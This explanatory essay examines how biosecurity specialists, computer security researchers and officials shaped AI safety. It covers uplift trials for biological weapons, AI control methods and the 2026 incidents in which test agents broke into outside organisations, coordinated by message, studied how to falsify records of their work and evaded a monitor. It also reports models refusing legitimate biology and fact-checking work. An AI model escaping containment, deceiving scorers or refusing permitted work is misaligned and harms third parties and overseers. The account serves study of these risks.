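Test scores were only part of the reason. Anthropic had also measured uplift, how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. It gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who had used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

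Earlier trials of this kind had found little effect. In 2023, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference between its results and RAND's to better models. But it was also testing its own product with its own scoring system, and it concedes that a written plan is an imperfect proxy for an attack.

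Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help someone with a basic scientific education make a weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. It called the safeguards it applied a precaution. Under that rule, doubt about a model's safety is enough to require safeguards, and a developer would need strong evidence of safety to remove them.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) put more of the burden of proof on those who warn of the risk. In their review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, first released in December 2024, they found the research on AI and biological risk young, often speculative and weak in its methods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and asked for more rigorous studies. Both positions are consistent with the evidence available at the time, but they differ on what a company should do before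 better evidence arrives.

### The Active Site trial

Many sceptics stress tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text does not convey. An experienced biologist can tell by eye whether cells are healthy and knows steps that a written protocol leaves out. If such skill is essential, a chatbot that passes every virology exam may still do little to help a beginner in a laboratory.

Anthropic tried to test this in 2024 with a pilot study of eight people. Anthropic found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. But the tasks were basic, and eight people are too few to show much either way. Anthropic then helped pay for a much larger study.

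Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

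Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that their main measure of success would be completing all three core tasks.

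Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well about three times in four. It does not mean there is a 76 per cent chance that AI is useless. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

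Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, or roughly 14 and 31 people. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is much better evidence of how often novices with AI succeed than of how much the AI helps them. Four successes out of 77 are consistent with a true rate of between 2 and 13 per cent, so most novices with the AI of mid-2025 would have failed in these conditions, even if it helped them a little.

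There are signs that AI did help a little. With AI, 53 of 77 people succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 42 of 76 without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result isn't firm, but it is a reason to run another trial.

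The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task, and the novices would have had trouble noticing. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what they were looking at. Heavy users did no better than light ones at keeping cells alive. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners need to watch somebody do the work.

Active Site made the trial easier than a real attack by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting participants tackle the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. But the trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask anyone for help and had only four hours of training in using AI. The models were also several generations behind those available by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate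 of the worst that frontier AI could do.

The funders included Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and staff from six AI companies helped design the trial. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. It is also unclear which result the companies would have preferred, because low uplift would have made their products look safe, while high uplift would have justified the safeguards some had already installed.

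### Novices at a keyboard

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, ran a different study with SecureBio. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background. The other 47 did, and they took on the tasks that required programming.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues could compare the novices with AI to experts on four of the tests, and the novices scored higher on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

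The comparison with experts may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A few participants also found published answers to some questions online. But even the lower end of the confidence interval is a large effect, and these problems are probably too small to explain all of it.

The two studies are compatible. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, compared them in *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) and concluded that the knowledge barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Katelyn Jetelina and a fellow epidemiologist reach much the same view in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), and they expect physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

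Turner also raises a case that neither study covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and pays a cloud laboratory to carry it out. Trained staff or robots at these laboratories do the work on a customer's instructions. Most of the obstacles that stopped Active Site's participants would then disappear, and the laboratory's checks on its customers would matter more than the novice's manual skill.

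### What the experts had predicted

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of the predictions were too high.

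| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the work best but had the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them were noisy.

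Judging by the median forecasts, the virologists predicted AI's effect more accurately than the superforecasters did, though the headline comparison doesn't show this. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, which was closer to the trial's pooled estimate than the doubling the superforecasters expected. The virologists mainly overestimated what beginners could do without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn.

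The result changed opinions about the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

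The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. That result would have raised their median estimate to 0.7 per cent. They evidently saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. They expected only 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent with 2030 models.

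### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think the trial should have tested experts instead of novices. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they will benefit from a better model long before novices do. If developers wait for a novice to succeed in a laboratory, the warning may come years too late.

History gives this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The person who sent the 2001 anthrax letters was probably a senior American biodefence researcher. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that Aum's biological programme failed because of specific gaps in its knowledge, and that current AI could plausibly have filled them.

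In 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for dangerous biological work. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Jetelina writes that one case may have involved a state or military research group. In an Anthropic trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists, those using AI scored an average of 0.64 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those without it. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

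The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. The United States would have about 300 such people, but the expected number among its roughly 200,000 biologists with doctorates would be only 0.2. A technology that helped everyone a little might then be more dangerous than one that helped experts a lot. This calculation assumes that expertise and intent are unrelated, which the anthrax case gives some reason to doubt.

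The rarest requirement for a biological attack may be the intent to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a bioweapon. This is a good reason to think the risk is low now, but it is less reassuring about the future, because AI could give the skills to people who would have been put off by years of scientific training or found out during it.

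Measuring how much AI helps experts is difficult because their experience varies so much: one may have three years and another twenty. The critics suggest giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's results. Nobody appears to have run such a trial in a physical laboratory, although it would most directly measure how much AI helps the people who could be dangerous first.

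### What a benchmark score leaves out

Turner's longer review from August 2026 examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces the review and lists dozens of the organisations that do or fund this research.

For AI to help someone carry out a biological attack, a model has to be able to give the right answer, and the user has to get that answer out of it and recognise that it is right. The user also has to want to do harm, obtain the materials and carry out the work by hand. The Virology Capabilities Test covers only whether the model can answer correctly. The Scale AI study added users and the Active Site study added part of the manual work, but no test of a model can measure how many people want to commit mass murder.

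Benchmarks also become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, though a set of harder tasks still does. Recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks. A high score on an old test is therefore poor evidence of new danger, but progress on the harder tasks may be worth watching.

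Safeguards can block legitimate work, as Turner found when he asked a group of Claude agents, and later other models, to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model refused because of the subject, so he did the checking himself. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on legitimate biology tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on tasks that concealed a hazard. Many of the combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, so these safeguards obstruct biologists without reliably preventing misuse.

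### What former officials propose

Raj Panjabi was the top biosecurity official at the White House in 2023 when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi recalls telling the adviser to wait. They had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal a real emergency, and data from nearby hospitals showed nothing unusual.

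He wants the same discipline for AI, with observable warning signs and a response to each that everyone has agreed in advance. He proposes three signs:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. To detect this, independent evaluators would have to test models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous DNA sequence that AI has designed, or runs it through an automated laboratory. Panjabi wants design tools to mark their output so that investigators can trace it.
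- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories would need to screen more of their orders and customers.

None of these signs concerns how a model answers dangerous questions. Panjabi accepts the sceptics' point that AI has not removed the physical barriers and treats it as a reason to watch those barriers closely. The Active Site trial is almost a direct test of his third sign, and by that measure the sign had not appeared with the models of mid-2025.

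His proposal needs numbers before anyone can use it. Sustained transmission between people is fairly clear, but "substantially" could mean a 1.4-fold improvement or a tenfold one. Independent testing and better screening would also be more useful before the warning signs appear than after.

*Deterrence by Resilience* came out of a project at Harvard's Belfer Center led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a former White House homeland security adviser. It describes tacit knowledge as a significant barrier to making bioweapons, but one that is shrinking as laboratories automate and AI gets better at diagnosing failed experiments. It recommends that Congress give a federal body, preferably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the power to set binding rules for models with dangerous biological abilities. Developers would have to test these models before release and report serious incidents,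 and the body could fine those that did not comply.

Some biosecurity specialists would extend AI rules to smaller models trained on biological data, because rules based on computing power miss them. They cite a review of about 370 such models by the research group Epoch AI, which found that fewer than 3 per cent of the accompanying papers described any safeguards.

Most of *Deterrence by Resilience* covers subjects other than AI-assisted bioweapons, including government weapons programmes, accidents and attacks on crops. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues doubt that controls on DNA orders would stop a determined state, and put more weight on detecting an outbreak early, tracing its source and limiting the damage. These measures would also be useful in a pandemic that had nothing to do with AI. The paper's framing differs from that of most safety frameworks and is closer to the broad view of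 biosecurity that Lentzos defended in 2019.

The federal government had adopted little of this by August 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but it covered only cybersecurity, not biology.

### What the specialists changed

Biosecurity specialists changed the details of how harm is defined more than the substance. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed biological risk as a category before SecureBio's virology test and the Active Site trial. Specialists advised developers on which tasks to worry about, but the idea that catastrophe is the gravest danger was already established, and the specialists who got a hearing mostly shared it. The risks that Lentzos wanted the field to remember, such as government programmes and laboratory accidents, have had much less influence on how companies test their models.

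Biosecurity specialists made more difference to what kind of evidence is accepted. Developers once relied mainly on exam-style questions, and now they help to pay for randomised trials with human participants. It is hard to say how much of this change the specialists caused, since Anthropic was running its own laboratory pilot in 2024. But Active Site and SecureBio set a higher standard than the early company studies had met, and they publish their results even when the effects are smaller than some people had expected.

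The remedies have changed in practice but remain largely voluntary. Some of the most capable models now have filters on dangerous biological content. State laws in California and New York require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including biological ones, but no federal law does. It is unclear whether any developer has changed a biological threshold because of the Active Site trial. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated five days after the trial's results appeared, replaced the company's commitment to pause development with reports and plans for reducing risk. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues criticise the change but do not connect it with the trial, and the dates alone are not evidence of a link.

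Under a precautionary rule, the trial would not justify removing the safeguards, because its result allows for a more than twofold improvement and so cannot rule out serious uplift. The result does not prove uplift either, so a developer that acts only on such proof would have no grounds to act. The choice between these rules matters more than the trial did, and companies still make it themselves. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that no government body verifies the companies' decisions about thresholds, and that a company faces no penalty for weakening a voluntary commitment.

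This is an unusually smooth case of absorption. Developers adopted the specialists' tests, advice and some of their remedies, but kept the final say over releases. There was little resistance because a shared funder had already brought the two communities together. Developers have even begun to take up the idea of resilience on their own terms. In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to biodefence organisations and allied governments, and OpenAI decides which of them may use it.

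## Computer security researchers and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Computer security researchers brought AI safety a method for finding weaknesses in any system, while biosecurity specialists brought detailed knowledge of one kind of disaster. The security researchers had used their method on banks, browsers and voting machines long before frontier models existed. Computer security became urgent for AI developers in July 2026, when AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems.

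### Two ways of looking for danger

A security researcher starts with a threat model, a description of an asset worth protecting, an attacker who might want it and a way in. For a hospital, these might be its patient records, a criminal gang and a receptionist's weak password. The researcher then assumes that the attacker knows how the defences work, looks for the weakest point and can keep trying. The attacker's motives matter mainly as a guide to how much effort to expect.

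Alignment researchers focus on a model's motives, asking what its training has led it to aim at and whether it would act the same way outside a test. Good behavior in a test does not settle these questions, because a capable model may have learned to recognise tests.

The two groups also count failures differently. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks performs very well on average, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a more than 99.99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a real example. Of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, only six, or about 0.004 per cent, led to a break-in, but those six compromised three real organisations.

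Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called this outlook "the security mindset" in a 2008 essay. When a friend was surprised that the maker of a toy ant farm would post live ants to customers, Schneier was more interested that it would post them to any address he wrote on the card. Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase in 2017 to argue that people building advanced AI needed the same mindset, so at least one founder of AI safety admired security researchers well before the 2026 break-ins.

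### What AI safety took from security

Adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, was an early area of overlap between computer security and AI research. In 2013, researchers showed that a program could be made to mislabel a picture by changes too small for a person to notice. Others proposed defences, but often tested them only against attackers who did not adapt to the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the information that standard attacks use. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of them completely and one partly.

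Much the same happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and similar attacks. They got past most of these defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

Red-teaming comes from military exercises in which some officers play the enemy. Security firms adopted the term for authorised break-ins, and AI developers now use it for almost any attempt to make a model misbehave. Feffer and colleagues (2024) found that AI red-teaming exercises differed widely in purpose, setting and the decisions that followed. They warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

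The AI field has been slower to adopt computer security's norms for disclosing flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publishes. AI has no equally settled deadline, and in 2024 a group of researchers asked developers to promise not to sue or ban people who tested models in good faith. The companies followed part of this custom in 2026. OpenAI told the victim on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and told the public a day later. Security researchers and others then pressed OpenAI to share what it had learned (Fortune, 2026), and it published a long technical account in August.

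Some researchers also took new roles. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break the defences described above, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies attacks on AI models, became chair of the OpenAI board's safety and security committee in 2024. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic before he founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous abilities in AI systems.

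Alignment researchers also adopted the security method. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, proposed treating a capable model as an attacker inside the company. In their experiment, GPT-4 wrote computer programs, and a red team told it to hide flaws in some of them. The researchers then tried to catch the flaws using a weaker model they trusted and a small number of human checks. The method does not require knowing the capable model's true goals.

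### RAND's security levels

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of protection, based on which attackers the defences should probably be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
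| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep model weights on a few tightly controlled systems and to give fewer people access to them. They thought reaching the fifth security level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

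The scale fitted easily into frontier safety frameworks. In 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind began recommending a RAND security level for each of its capability thresholds. The thresholds mark how dangerous a model has become, and the RAND levels specify how hard it should be to steal. Security specialists therefore defined the levels of protection, but developers still decided when each level applied.

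Every attacker on RAND's scale is a person or organisation trying to steal a model. After the events of July 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added to the usual risk of theft the risk that the company's own models might hack their way out.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for looking beyond the model in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. If someone asks a chatbot for a persuasive email to a hospital's staff, the model has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, because the harmful part is a link that the sender will add later. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners. They also wanted people from outside AI companies to lead red-teaming and use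 it to learn what attackers could soon do.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that safety is sometimes a property of the model. One reason to agree is that some abilities could do so much damage that nobody should rely on the defences around them. Another is that an agent working alone for hours makes many choices that no user made for it. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mostly about deliberate misuse, and they had accepted in an earlier essay that alignment helps prevent accidents.

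Experiments that followed the 2026 break-ins support both sides. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which the company changed a model's surroundings. The model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic compared different models in similar simulations of its own incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. It warns against reading much into the exact rates, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the models' surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that testing a model alone is a poor guide to how safely a product will work, but the choice of model also matters.

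### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work in isolation from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. AI-assisted monitoring raised the first alarm, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

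OpenAI invited two people from METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt from Redwood to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score them.

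The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and in September it added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

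Irregular, a specialist security firm, had built the environment in which the three incidents disclosed in July took place. The open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Dan Lahav, one of Irregular's founders, co-wrote RAND's report on model weights. The mistake therefore can't be explained by a general ignorance of security.

Fligstein and McAdam expect most shocks to come from neighbouring fields. This one came from the incumbents' own safety tests and hurt their neighbours.

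### A failure of containment or of conduct

Many security experts saw a familiar kind of failure. On the day OpenAI admitted its role, Mogull (2026) argued in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the agents had been pursuing the objective they were given. Luta Security, a consultancy, took the same view. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called both companies' cases containment stories in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He thought the controls that stop a human intruder would also stop an AI agent, but added that alignment had become a practical concern for security teams and that a model's own restraint was worth having as an extra layer of protection.

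Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, combined the two readings. He called the break-in "a major security failure" that OpenAI had turned into a publicity opportunity. He also compared the agents to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. He expects such behavior to continue because people can never specify a goal completely.

The agents' records are evidence against the idea that they simply did as OpenAI asked. METR found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Many studied how to falsify the records of their own work, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Faulty containment alone cannot explain why agents in the same tests made different choices. Mogull wrote before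 these records were public.

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By the end of August it blamed both. In September it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favours evidence that justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It regretted having relied on what Claude said to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

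The new reading rested on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to identify the system as real. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It attacked far less often once the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

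Anthropic still names the open connection as the immediate cause. That is compatible with its later reading, since either a sealed environment or a more cautious model would have prevented the break-ins. The two readings have different implications for later models. Developers will have to rely more on how models choose to act if models get better at escaping, but they will have to rely on containment if nobody can reliably measure those choices before release.

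The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. Security engineers want each layer of defence to work even if another fails. But when Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the incident as not real. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. An engineer unfamiliar with how models justify their actions might have counted the monitor as an independent safeguard.

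OpenAI's missed warnings show what can happen when the two ways of thinking stay separate. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, repaired the system, and let the tests resume two days later. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI later conceded that such behavior does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

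A developer can benefit from either explanation. A configuration error sounds easy to fix and casts no doubt on the product, while a story about an astonishingly capable model can distract from poor engineering, as Schneier suspected. This is a reason to give the records and experiments more weight than either company's first announcement.

### What the companies changed

The view that the break-ins were failures of containment shaped the first remedies. Both companies paused cybersecurity tests, strengthened the isolation of their test environments and added monitors that could intervene during a test. Anthropic also required outside testers to seal the environment from the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn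 out to be false.

One of the new rules draws more on the study of how agents behave. Testers must confirm that a task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible one tend to look for a way around it. OpenAI had found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its test had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The alignment interpretation had more influence on training. OpenAI began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

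Anthropic traced part of its problem to its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained only one of them with exercises that teach a model to accept failure at a blocked task. It released the other because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake, which better network security would not have corrected.

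The security reading largely determined what the companies had to fix before they could resume work, but they came to rely mainly on the alignment reading to explain what had happened and plan future models. The incumbents adjusted quickly, partly because the events resembled what they had long predicted. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators warned on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get.

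### The December test

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 12.

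The conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product, or how the model would fare against an alert security team.

Even so, progress had been very fast. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier AISI network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts, AISI reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July break-in, never solved Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a separate set of tests, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra still solved only 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none in the most difficult category.

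Developers had listed cyber risk since the first frameworks. By December it was the risk with the most direct evidence, including real victims. No developer's biological tests had produced evidence of that kind. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest cyber threshold, which covers models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. Within days of the Zero Energy result, news outlets were also reporting a dispute over the companies' cryptography research.

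### Whether security researchers gained authority

Some security experts saw the July break-ins as evidence against restricting AI models, a conclusion that challenges the dominant framing more than any of the remedies did. Schneier thinks attempts to control dangerous abilities through restricted access, refusals or a pause in research are futile, because open models will soon match the restricted ones. He argues that restrictions hurt defenders in the meantime. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to analyse the attack after the best American models blocked the work. Luta Security also advised against tighter restrictions on public models.

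Hugging Face's experience is a serious argument against blanket refusals. But the December result weakens the broader claim, because models went from never solving the network to always solving it in one generation. If open models are only a few months behind, as Schneier says, restricting the newest models would still give defenders those months to prepare, provided they have access to them. OpenAI did not adopt Schneier's view, and responded to Astra's abilities by testing its safeguards more.

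The outsiders did not form the kind of coalition that Fligstein and McAdam think a transformation requires. Schneier wanted fewer restrictions on models, while McKerchar wanted better containment. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigations that would trace misconduct back to a model's training. These demands were compatible, but no organisation combined them and pressed the companies to accept them.

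Security researchers did little to change the definition of harm, the first of the four tests. Before 2026, the dominant framing already included misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control. The new element was harm to a third party during a safety test, before release, which the field learned about from the incidents themselves.

Security researchers did more to change what counts as evidence. Developers and government testers now turn off models' safeguards and test them against hardened networks, as someone planning for a determined attacker would. They also treat the record of a real incident as evidence about a model. However, alignment researchers still play a large part in interpreting that evidence, and METR's account relies heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning.

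OpenAI and Anthropic have substantially changed how they run risky tests, which now require isolation, continuous monitoring and defined limits. The companies imposed these rules on themselves and their contractors, and they can revise most of them, as they could the old ones, until a court or legislature acts. California has sued OpenAI over the July break-in.

Security staff have gained some power over daily work. When OpenAI's monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Security staff appear to have won more power than biosecurity specialists, but it covers experiments and not the decision to sell a model. OpenAI's internal safety group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Kolter's committee can delay a release, but in 2025 he declined to tell the Associated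 Press whether it had ever done so.

By these criteria, the outcome so far is absorption. Security researchers became more prominent and gained authority over how developers run their tests, but company leaders and boards kept the final say over releases.

Outside investigators have even less control. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, excluded its own remedies from the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR admits it was aware while writing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Anthropic later voluntarily agreed to more generous terms, which give METR eight weeks to work and records from outside the dates of the incidents, and allow staff to share confidential information.

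## National security officials and the government AI institutes

After biosecurity and computer security specialists joined the debate, company leaders still had the final say over which models to release. A government could take that power away, so Fligstein and McAdam treat the state's attitude as one of the main factors in whether outsiders succeed in invading a field. National security officials complicate this claim because they are part of the state but also newcomers to AI safety, with their own idea of the danger. Britain and the United States both gave that idea more prominence in 2025 when they removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

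### New names for two institutes

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributes the new name to the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, and closer ties to the country's defence scientists and cyber security agency.

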